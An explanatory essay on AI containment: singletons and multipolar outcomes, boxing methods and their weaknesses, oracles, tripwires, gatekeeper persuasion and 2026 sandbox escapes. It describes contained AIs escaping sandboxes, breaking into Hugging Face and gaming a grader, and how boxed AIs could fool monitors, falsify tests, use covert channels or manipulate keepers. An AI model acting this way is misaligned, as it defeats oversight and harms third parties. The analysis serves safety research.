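# Is one powerful AI held in containment safer than many competing ones?

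## What is being compared when one contained AI is set against many competing ones?

Containment, or boxing, means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, regardless of its goals. In its simplest form, one organisation builds one very capable AI and cuts it off from the outside world, and a small group of keepers (the people and institutions that control it) decides what goes in and what comes out. In practice, several companies in the United States and China build rival systems, sell access to them, and sometimes publish the model files for anyone to download. People who worry about very capable AI disagree about which arrangement is safer, partly because the two differ in more than one respect.

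### Alignment and containment

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, especially his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue goals that its developers, or humanity at large, would endorse. An AI with other goals is misaligned.

Bostrom treats the difficulty as a principal-agent problem, like the one an employer has with an employee whose aims differ from the employer's. Whoever pays for an AI project has this problem with the project's staff, and the staff have it with the AI. Watching the AI's behaviour isn't enough, because a misaligned system may behave well for as long as misbehaving would get it caught. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, describes the two remaining kinds of remedy, which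 are motivation selection, which tries to shape what the AI wants, and capability control, which restricts what it can do and includes boxing.

A boxed AI with no contact with the world is useless, so every box has an opening somewhere. A note in *Superintelligence 13* raises the worry that a box mostly buys time, because an unconstrained AI can overtake the contained one once some other developer takes less care. Containment on its own would then work rather like a slowdown in research, which helps while people look for something better. This may be too pessimistic, since a well-controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its developers' goals, or might at least help them reach a more stable position.

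### Singletons and decisive leads

Bostrom calls a world with one power at the top a "singleton", a term that is easy to misread as "one AI". In a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition but already held that a singleton could contain many independent minds. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

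A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom also counts a moral code, if everyone comes to follow it and it enforces itself. All of these can solve global coordination problems. For instance, a singleton could stop an arms race or prevent one state or clique from using a technological lead to take everything for itself.

The drawback is that a bad singleton ruins the whole civilisation. In a divided world, a state that adopts a ruinous system loses ground to its competitors, some of its people leave, and its neighbours offer a better example or invade. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton faces none of these pressures and might also be permanently stable if surveillance became good enough. He still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

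A superintelligence sealed in a box is therefore not a singleton, because it controls nothing. Its keepers might become one if the work they get out of it makes them too powerful to challenge. A world government that licensed fifty competing AI companies and could shut any of them down would also be a singleton, even with many AIs under it.

In the usual account, AI leads to a singleton when one project gains a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), another part of the reading guide, gives Bostrom's definition of this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project reaches that level if its lead over the next project grows large enough. The size of the lead depends heavily on how fast the final progress to superintelligence is. If progress accelerates steeply, a project that started only slightly later could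 still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, leading projects were between a few months and a few years ahead of their followers.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, thought this unlikely. New technologies normally spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. In 2014, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars across the industry. A single developer with $100 billion to spend would need a hundredfold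 jump to reach the same output, which is still enormous. Christiano's argument that new technologies spread doesn't depend on the size of the budget, and it has held up better.

Arnold and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar outcome, the opposite of a singleton, as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. "Unipolar" and "multipolar" describe how power is distributed, not how many AI systems exist or who can access them.

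### Four quantities that get merged

"One AI" can refer to a count of at least three different things.

- **Projects.** A project is an organisation, or several merged into one, that develops frontier AI. Proposals for a national or international AI effort are about this number. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* takes it up as a question of its own, and its tentative answer is that merging the Western projects would probably do net harm.
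- **Systems.** A system is a trained model together with all its running copies under one operator. A single project may run several, such as a public model and a stronger internal one.
- **Copies.** A copy is one running instance. A system may run thousands at once, and whether they act as one agent or as a crowd depends on how they communicate and what each of them is trying to do.

The remaining quantity is the hold: how tightly the operator of each system restricts what it can reach and who can use it.

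These can vary independently. Suppose a company publishes its model's weights, the files needed to run it, and a thousand firms install them. One project still produced the model, but there are now a thousand systems, each with its own operator and degree of containment, and the original developer controls none of them. Grace argues that the instances of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control them and they don't form a strategic unit. She also separates the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it, since a project may employ thousands of people and be controlled by five.

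There can be one AI system or many, and they can be contained or open, which gives four arrangements. "Open" here means that a system has wide contact with the world and many users. Systems with published weights are the most open.

| | Contained | Open |
|---|---|---|
| **One system** | One project seals its system, and keepers ration its use. This is the old proposal. | One project connects its system to the whole economy and has no rival. |
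| **Many systems** | Several projects each seal their strongest systems. | Several projects sell or publish their systems and compete for users. This is roughly the present market. |

The familiar debate compares the top left cell (one contained AI) with the bottom right (many uncontained ones), which changes both the number of systems and whether they are contained. The argument that a sealed system is safer because it cannot reach the internet is a reason to prefer the left column, but it applies equally to five sealed systems in five laboratories. The objection that a monopolist would have too much power is a reason to avoid the top row, and it still applies if the monopolist opens its system to paying customers. Each argument addresses only one of the two differences, so neither supports the diagonal comparison in which it usually appears.

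The two dimensions affect each other. A developer with rivals close behind has a commercial reason to loosen containment, which is the worry in the reading group's note about the contained AI that someone else overtakes. The top left cell is also hard to stay in, because something has to stop everyone else from building a second system, whether an agreement, a government or the leading project itself. Anything able to do that worldwide and indefinitely would be well on the way to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Those who want one contained AI are, in effect, also asking for a strong political institution around it, and effective containment is very little evidence that the institution would be a good one.

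### The harms that count

Comparing the four cells requires a list of what could go wrong. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on labour markets and human autonomy. That division suits an assessment of AI in general, but choosing between one system and many requires a list that takes more account of who holds what. Four harms cover most of the argument.

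Containment is mainly meant to prevent loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The number of systems may also matter, because every additional project is another chance for someone to make a mistake.

Misuse by outsiders means that people who did not help develop a system use it to do damage, for example to attack computer networks or design a pathogen. How easily they can do so depends on how widely the system is available and whether someone can steal its files.

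Seizure of power by the keepers means that the people in charge of an AI system use it to gain control that nobody else can check. This can happen even when the AI works exactly as intended. Perfect containment and perfect alignment to the keepers' wishes offer no protection, and both might make the harm worse by making the system a more dependable tool. This harm gets less attention in general surveys of AI risk than the others. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, give it no chapter of its own.

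Conflict or drift among many systems covers the damage that arises between AIs, or between the groups that deploy them, when none of them has taken over. Arms races are the obvious example. Bostrom's paper describes a slower one, in which competition selects for whatever survives and leads a whole population to an outcome that none of its members would have chosen. A single system would have no rivals, although its copies might still interact badly with one another.

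How much weight each harm deserves depends on what one expects AI to become, and experts disagree widely about that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert views into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first actor with superintelligence to overpower all others while keeping the system under control, so almost all that matters is who the keepers are. The "extinction" camp expects equally fast progress but thinks humans will lose control, so the keepers' intentions hardly matter. A looser "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without giving anyone a decisive military advantage, and it worries about concentrated wealth and mass manipulation. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about containment and still rank the four cells differently.

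### Where things stand in December 2026

The world today is in the bottom row of the table, spread across both columns. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which gives a rough idea of how many firms see themselves as near the frontier. No company is clearly ahead. At its most expensive setting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the main ranking from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it only ties with its rivals one setting lower.

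AI companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. In November OpenAI published a chart of how well its models predict text after their initial training. It shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to the current GPT-6.2 and, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The chart is decent evidence that the most capable models are unreleased, but it's a weak guide to how much more the internal model can do, because it leaves out everything that later training adds. Developers control these unreleased models more tightly than their products, though several AI agents got out of test environments during 2026.

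Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights were released on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the figure depends a good deal on when it is measured.

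Other estimates land close by:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.
- Mozilla, which advocates for open models, gets about 4.4 months from data on how long a task AI can complete, as Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for leading Chinese models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

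These methods differ enough that their rough agreement is more persuasive than any single number. All of them measure the distance to models that the public can use. Raschka cautions that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the distance to the true frontier is probably longer. Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. The files of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips. A well-funded company or a government can manage that, but a lone hobbyist can't run the largest models.

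A lead of three or four months is near the bottom of the historical range that Bostrom gave for leading projects. How much it matters depends on how fast AI improves during those months. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of the dominance view, who argued that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If progress is steadier, anyone with enough hardware will be able to match today's best public system in three or four months, without its developer's permission.

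## How would a powerful AI be sealed off, and where is each method weak?

Each developer can decide how tightly to contain its own system. Computer scientists were working on a version of containment long before anyone had a powerful AI. In the 1970s they asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner, which they called the confinement problem. Some information has to get out, because the owner needs a copy of the bill, and a dishonest program could hide private data in the figures. Data can leak through storage that outsiders read later, through legitimate outputs such as the bill, or through covert channels, which were never meant to carry information.

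A boxed AI poses the same problem, except that the program may look for the leaks itself. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) start from the theory that an AI with almost any goal will also come to seek self-preservation and more resources. Such an AI would have reasons to falsify its safety tests and tamper with whatever monitors it. They suggest that even if this theory is wrong, it sets an upper limit on how hard containment could be.

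*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises four classes of methods from Bostrom's book for limiting what an AI can do: boxing, stunting, tripwires and incentives. Stunting gives the AI inferior hardware or data, tripwires shut it down when something looks dangerous, and incentives make it depend on a reward that humans control.

### Physical isolation

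An air gap separates a computer from all outside networks. For a large AI, this means a cluster of machines in one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. Metal shielding can also block radio signals, and guards can control what people carry in and out. This deals with the most obvious danger, that the AI copies itself over a network or attacks computers elsewhere.

Babcock and colleagues were mainly interested in laboratory tests, where an AI can be disconnected from outside networks. They still thought this air gap inadequate, because it doesn't protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from interference. If an AI alters its own test results, its keepers may approve its release, so it doesn't need to break out.

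Covert channels are a further weakness. Yampolskiy explains in *The AI containment problem* that the designers of a confinement system do not anticipate them. Computers give off heat and draw varying amounts of power, and in principle anything that a program can vary and an outsider can measure could carry a signal. Engineers can block the channels they know about, but they can't show that they have found them all.

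The usual reply is to put more barriers inside the air gap, such as software sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones). Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major product of this kind they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. New flaws were turning up at a rate that suggested many more. Large AI systems make this worse, because they run on graphics processors whose driver software is complicated and needs deep access to the machine.

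Several flawed layers can be much better than one. If each of three layers had a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail in one case in a thousand. But the same attacker faces every layer, and whatever lets it beat one probably helps it beat the next. In the worst case, the extra layers add no protection and the risk stays at 10 per cent. Babcock and colleagues therefore want the layers to be as different as possible, with alarms that let the developers shut the system down after a failed attempt.

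### Narrow output channels

Keepers can also restrict the AI's output. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) proposes a protocol in which keepers ask only "safe questions" and accept only a restricted set of answers. A safe question is one that people could answer without the AI given enough time and money, such as which of several workable research approaches will succeed first. Simple programs that cannot release the AI handle the exchange. Babcock and colleagues describe a similar measure, in which the AI answers a small number of yes-or-no questions and a secure shuffle of the answers removes any message hidden in their pattern.

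This method aims to make persuasion impossible, and it looks strong on that point. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most twenty bits of information, too little to build much of an argument, while a page of English prose carries a few thousand.

But an AI can also do harm through its choice of plan, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough for that. A sequence of *k* such answers can pick out one of 2<sup>*k*</sup> plans, so twenty answers select among 1,048,576. If one plan in a thousand contains a harmful flaw that the keepers would not notice, about a thousand of those plans are harmful, and an AI that prefers one of them can steer towards it. With five answers there are only 32 plans, and the chance that any is harmful is about 3 per cent. In general, if a share *p* of the possible plans is harmful, the keepers are reasonably safe only while 2<sup>*k*</sup> × *p* stays well below one,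 and each additional question doubles that product.

The keepers can lower *p* by writing all the options themselves and leaving out any they don't understand, which is roughly what the safe-question rule does. But then the AI can't contribute anything that people hadn't already thought of.

A more exotic measure is to encrypt the AI itself. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with scrambled data without unscrambling it, so everything the AI sends out is unreadable until a keeper decrypts it. This could close many accidental channels. But it slows computation enormously, and the decrypted answer is as persuasive or misleading as it would be without encryption.

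### Oracles

An oracle is a contained AI that may only answer questions. It can give long answers in ordinary language, which makes it far more useful than a machine that can only say yes or no. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Bostrom had made a more hopeful case in a mailing-list post, *Re: Passive AI*. He argued that a sensible user of an oracle could begin with questions whose answers make the later steps safer, including how to use the oracle itself. A careless user might ask something dangerous, but such a person would otherwise presumably have built an unsafe AI with direct power over the world. It also seemed easier to him to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly world-changing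 AI. The argument is persuasive about the order in which to do things, but it depends on the oracle answering those first questions honestly, which is in doubt.

The weakness of an oracle is that people read its answers and act on them. An oracle whose goal is to give accurate answers would do better with more computing power and easier questions, so it has a reason to influence the people who supply both. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, expect that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users this way, and that a very intelligent one might be good at it. They propose two designs that remove the motive.

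In the counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. A machine then waits to see what happens and scores the answer against it. When the answer isn't hidden, people read it and the oracle gets no score. An oracle that maximizes only its score therefore does best to answer as if nobody will read the answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating readers. For instance, the keepers could ask for next month's rainfall, hide one answer in a hundred, and use the other ninety-nine.

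The low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list, and its reward depends only on how well that one answer works out, not on anything after that. The short list limits how much information can reach users, for the same reasons as the yes-or-no channel.

Both designs have a narrow range. The counterfactual oracle works for questions that will be settled without its help, so it can make forecasts but can't design something that nobody would build without reading its answer. It also predicts what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, which is a poor guide when seeing the forecast would change people's behaviour. Both designs also need an AI whose only goal is a high score. Giving an AI a particular goal is a simpler form of the alignment problem, and containment was supposed to work whatever the AI's goals were.

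Bostrom also suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all the oracles agree on it. This would partly protect against a single dishonest oracle.

### Simulated worlds

Developers could also create an AI inside a simulated world whose laws prevent anything that happens there from affecting the outside. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed this in 2010 as an ideal called the "leakproof" singularity, and Yampolskiy's protocol was a response to him. Developers could watch how the AI behaves in many circumstances, and even let it build more capable successors in the simulation, before deciding whether to give any of them access to the real world.

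Chalmers thought a perfectly sealed simulation was impossible, or at least pointless. People have to observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and doing so lets out information that affects them. An AI that knew enough about human psychology could behave in a way that got its observers to release it, even if it never talked to them.

So information has to stay out of the simulation as well. The keepers should not talk to the AI or let it read human writing, and they should remove signs that somebody designed its world. How well this can work depends on how much an intelligent system can infer from very little information. Babcock and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who has speculated that a tiny amount of data would tell a superintelligence a great deal about how the world works. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, thinks such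 knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. The theoretical work is not good enough to settle the disagreement.

Today's leading models can't be sealed off from information about the world, because they have already learned from an enormous amount of human text, including books on psychology and computer security and very probably the literature on AI boxing. A developer could start again with a system that has read none of this, but nobody knows how to make one that is nearly as capable. When Babcock and colleagues looked for an existing example of an AI cut off from information about the world, they suggested DeepMind's system for playing Atari games.

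Withholding information from an AI also conflicts with much of alignment research, which tries to teach an AI what people value and so has to show it a lot about people. The same information would help the AI manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues hope that some subset of it would be enough to teach the AI human values without enabling it to manipulate people. However, they expect that withholding information will become less effective as AI learns more about human values.

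Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems because he thought them almost certainly safer than giving an AI a physical body. He added that if the inhabitants of the simulation were conscious, switching it off could amount to killing them, so it might be better to slow it down.

### Limits on ability

Stunting is meant to keep the AI too weak to escape. Developers can give it less computing power or leave subjects out of its training data. They can also wipe its memory between sessions so that it cannot accumulate knowledge about the people who question it or continue an earlier plan.

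The people containing an AI would want it to be capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to escape. That level may not exist for the work people most want from superintelligence, and anyone looking for it by trial and error would sometimes exceed it. The danger of doing so depends on how fast AI progresses. If ability rises gradually, tests of each version give some warning about the next, but if it jumps, a system might become able to escape between two tests.

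Ability also has several components, so it might be possible to limit some and leave others intact. Babcock and colleagues borrow a list from Bostrom that separates skills such as hacking, social manipulation, long-range planning and technological research. An AI that was good only at chemistry would be fairly easy to contain, but the useful skills overlap with the dangerous ones. A good programmer understands how software goes wrong, which also helps with hacking, and an assistant that can tell what people want from a vague request has some of what it would need to persuade them.

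Incentives are meant to make cooperation worthwhile for the AI without reducing its abilities. As Alfonseca and colleagues point out, the AI may doubt that people will deliver the reward or notice when it has earned one. An AI with those doubts would have a reason to take control of the reward mechanism, and its keepers would again have to rely on the box to contain it.

### Tripwires

A tripwire monitors a running AI and shuts it down when it detects something suspicious. Babcock and colleagues distinguish technical tripwires, which watch how the program runs, from semantic ones, which look at the content of its thoughts or plans. A technical tripwire might go off when the AI changes its own code, and a semantic one when it starts planning to deceive its developers. The semantic tripwire is much more valuable because it could catch the deception before the AI acts on it.

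In 2017, some researchers thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires because nobody knew how an advanced AI would work inside. That has partly changed, since many current models write out much of their reasoning as text, which a second program can check for signs of trouble. The text does not always accurately reflect the computation behind it, so finding no signs of trouble is only moderate evidence of good intentions.

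An AI that controls its own hardware could remove a tripwire, and one that knows where the tripwires are could avoid them. This is a reason to combine tripwires with boxing. Barriers inside the system can keep the AI from disabling its monitors or learning what they detect, and developers can add fake escape routes that set off an alarm.

People can undermine containment more easily than the AI can. A tripwire that gives a false alarm in one session out of a thousand will give about one a day in a laboratory that runs a thousand sessions a day. Staff who get used to false alarms may ignore the tripwire or switch it off. Babcock and colleagues also raise the possibility that an alarm should hide the details of what set it off, because they might be a message from the AI to whoever investigates.

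The developers' response to a real alarm also matters. If they adjust the system and rerun it until the alarm stays quiet, they can't tell from the silence whether the system has become safe or only better at avoiding that alarm.

### Human gatekeepers

An AI that cannot break out of containment might still persuade the person who decides whether to release it. It wouldn't have to lie. If it could cure diseases, it could argue that people are dying while it stays contained, and its keepers might have good reasons to find that convincing.

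The best-known evidence on this comes from role-plays that Yudkowsky began in 2002. Two people talk through a text channel for at least two hours. One plays an AI in a box, and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out but has said beforehand that nothing would persuade them to. The gatekeeper must keep talking but can win by refusing until time runs out. Both players agree to publish only the result.

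Yudkowsky played the AI and won the first two games, which were for small sums. He later played three more for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Other people have since run their own versions.

The AI player's three wins in five games would be remarkable if the gatekeepers had behaved as real ones would, but the transcripts are secret, so nobody else can tell. A gatekeeper might have given in to an argument that would also work on a trained professional, or to one that only makes sense in a game, such as that a win for the AI would be good publicity for AI safety. The gatekeepers were volunteers from a small circle of people already interested in the subject, and nothing terrible would happen if they lost. The sample is also so small that, even at face value, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent.

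Yampolskiy called the protocol unscientific and said it was designed to show that confinement is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the games as showing that oracles are open to manipulation, which is more than the games can support. They are evidence against one narrow claim, that no intelligent person who had firmly decided to refuse could change their mind within two hours. They give no usable estimate of how often a real gatekeeper would fail. They could also understate the risk, since Yudkowsky is not a superintelligence and real gatekeepers would be exposed for much longer than an evening.

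*Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests training staff to recognise when the AI is trying to persuade them, rotating them in shifts and limiting how long each person spends with it. Requiring several people to agree before anything leaves containment would also help, particularly if some of them never talk to the AI. Yampolskiy's protocol goes further by letting only simple programs interact with the AI. But the people who maintain those programs could change them, so the protocol still relies on human gatekeepers, though they are further from the AI.

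Only a few people need to deal with a contained AI directly, so a project can screen and train them carefully. Babcock and colleagues see this as an advantage over ordinary corporate security, where any of thousands of employees might click on a malicious link. But those few people get all the AI's attention, may be under great stress, and will be targets for spies. One of them might also release the AI on purpose, believing it deserves to be free. None of this requires persuasion by the AI, and we can't learn anything about it from the role-plays.

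### Safety against usefulness

All these methods become safer as the AI becomes less useful. Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures into three levels by what they would cost a developer.

| Level | Cost to the developer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small enough for routine use | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines |
| Medium | Modest, with total costs still of the same order | Clearing what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs, independent live supervision, specialised hardware |
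| Heavy | Severe loss of speed and function | A few shuffled yes-or-no answers, fully encrypted computation, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

Babcock and colleagues doubt that light containment would hold a superintelligence. It is mainly useful for projects that don't expect to produce anything dangerous, where it can keep a surprising system from getting out before the developers notice what they have. Most of the theoretical literature is about heavy containment. Babcock and colleagues expect this to be out of reach for any developer in a competitive race, because whoever adopted it would fall behind. If they are right, the methods with the best theoretical case are available only to a developer without close rivals, or to several developers who have all agreed to use them.

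The trade-off between usefulness and containment depends as much on whether people can check an answer without trusting the AI as on how much text leaves the box. A formal mathematical proof may be thousands of lines long, but a simple program can verify it and report only whether it is valid. The keepers can then learn that a theorem is true without reading anything the AI wrote. For problems of this kind, an oracle can be both very useful and quite tightly contained.

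Most of what people want from a superintelligence is hard to check. Suppose the keepers ask for a better computer chip. The AI gives them a design with billions of components, and no engineer can say what every one is for. They can test a prototype, but only in situations somebody thought of. If they build the chip and install it in a million machines, the AI will have had an enormous effect on the world through people following its instructions, without ever leaving its sealed room. An air gap doesn't prevent this, because the keepers approved the design's release.

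The keepers can refuse any design they don't fully understand. This would make them safer, but they would give up most of the advantage of having an AI more intelligent than themselves. A project that had spent a fortune on its AI would find this rule hard to keep, especially after the first few designs had worked well.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Alfonseca and colleagues argue mathematically that total containment is impossible in principle. The result got a lot of attention, helped by a Max Planck Society press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof is short and correct, but its conclusion is considerably narrower than that title.

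It builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

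Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a checker called *Harm* exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running that program on that input would harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, which first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever stops, carries out some procedure that definitely harms humans.
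3. Running *T* harms nobody, because it is a pure computation with no contact with the outside world. *HaltHarm* therefore harms humans if *T* stops, and only then.
4. Give *HaltHarm* to the checker. If it reports harm, *T* stops on input *I*. If it reports no harm, *T* runs forever.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

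The argument extends to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that its possible actions include at least one that harms humans. Deciding whether such a machine is safe would then be as hard as deciding it for all programs.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group in Cambridge, replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, which rules out a general test for almost any property of what programs do. The same reasoning would show that nobody can check whether a program prints a greeting, yet engineers routinely predict the behaviour of particular programs and have proved some complicated ones correct. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no general procedure can settle every mathematical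 statement.

An example that Alfonseca and colleagues use now supports this reply. They compare containment to the busy beaver problem, which asks how much a very small program can write before it stops. No general method can solve it, and in 2021 the case of machines with five internal states was still open. In 2024 an online collaboration settled that case with a computer-checked proof. This took decades of work on one tiny class of programs, which shows how hard individual cases can be, but the impossibility of a general method did not rule out a solution.

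CSER also rejects the added assumption. Developers could in principle build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They think a machine for tackling epidemics or climate change needs to use a general programming language and take the state of the world as input, so methods for restricted programs won't work on it. This disagreement is about engineering, so computability theory can't resolve it.

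The theorem is about a checker that must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A cautious checker can also answer "don't know", which the keepers can treat as a refusal. The press release quotes one of the team, Iyad Rahwan, as calling the containment algorithm unusable, but the keepers can handle a check that never finishes by setting a time limit, such as a week, and refusing to run any program that has no verdict by then. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions exist but say that some error rate will always remain. A cautious checker's errors can all be refusals of safe programs, which waste effort but hurt nobody. The keepers also need no algorithm to decide not to run a program at all.

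The theorem has even less to do with whether an AI can be sealed off. Step 3 of the proof works only if running *T* has no effect on the outside world, so the argument assumes perfect isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce the theorem by supposing that people have already contained the AI and want to know whether they can safely release it. A better title would have been that no single test can correctly decide, for every possible AI, whether to release it.

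The practical difficulty is probably worse. Nobody can write *Harm* even for one ordinary program, because that would require a precise definition of harm and an accurate forecast of how the world will respond. CSER accepts that real AI systems may be very hard to predict and calls this a great potential source of risk.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method, and that there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake. By that standard, no arrangement is acceptable. This is a reason not to build superintelligence, but it does not help in choosing between one system and many. He does say in passing that several AIs are harder to make safe than one, so he treats a single system as the simpler case.

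### What containment was meant to achieve

Most of the people who designed these methods expected them only to buy time. Yampolskiy hoped for no more than that from his protocol. Babcock and colleagues say containment is "not a long-term solution" and describe it as a tool for testing and developing AI with better safety properties. The two properties they have in mind are value learning, where an AI works out what humans value and acts on it, and corrigibility, where it helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist them. An AI with both would not need containment, but experience with software suggests that developers won't get either right at the first attempt, so they need a contained setting in which to make mistakes.

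This explains why an imperfect box can still be worth having. Keepers may be able to contain a system about as clever as they are for long enough to learn from it, even if they could not contain a much cleverer one. Chalmers imagined the keepers removing the barriers in stages as results came in, starting with limited communication and only later allowing contact with the physical world.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy point out in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that testing an AI of human-level or greater intelligence may itself be unsafe. Developers can't choose a strong enough box until they know how dangerous the system is, and they need the box to find that out. The sensible solution is to start with more containment than seems necessary, but this is also the most expensive option.

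Time may also be worth more to the AI than to its keepers. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought confinement impractical in the long run for this reason. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. One day for them would be more than 2,700 years for the prisoner, who could use that time to devise helpful advice that would also lead to its freedom. The speed is only an illustration, and current systems do not think continuously for thousands of subjective years. But the example is a reason to keep sessions short and few, and to stop once the keepers have learned what they needed to know.

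## How well has containment worked in practice?

Nobody has had to contain a superintelligence yet, so the evidence comes from AI companies training and testing their own models. They mostly do this inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can run code. Several of these sandboxes failed in 2026. The models that got out were trying to pass tests, and the known damage was limited. But they broke into other organisations' computers, and in the two main cases the models' developers took days or months to notice.

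### OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The copies of the models being tested were not allowed to use the internet or talk to each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions through flaws in a shared internal service. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model comparable in scale to OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.6 Sol.

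The copies were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. Copies that were stuck rarely gave up, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with each other came from those 198. Many had the right answer days before they stopped attacking Hugging Face, but they carried on because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

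OpenAI could have caught this much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw a copy using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They closed some of the holes, rebuilt the damaged service and let the tests resume. The rebuilt service came online on July 8, and copies reached the internet again that day. They broke into Hugging Face on July 11, and Hugging Face announced an attack on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, eleven days after the copies had regained internet access. OpenAI connected the copies' activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

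OpenAI had also left off many of the protections that surround its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. In a later experiment, the standard ChatGPT instructions and software made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. OpenAI's existing programs for checking models' written reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these tests either. OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through an expanded version of this monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay probably makes the new monitors look better than they are, since the people who built them knew what had happened.

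This is close to the problem Babcock and colleagues described in 2016, of having to choose a containment system before knowing how strong it needs to be.

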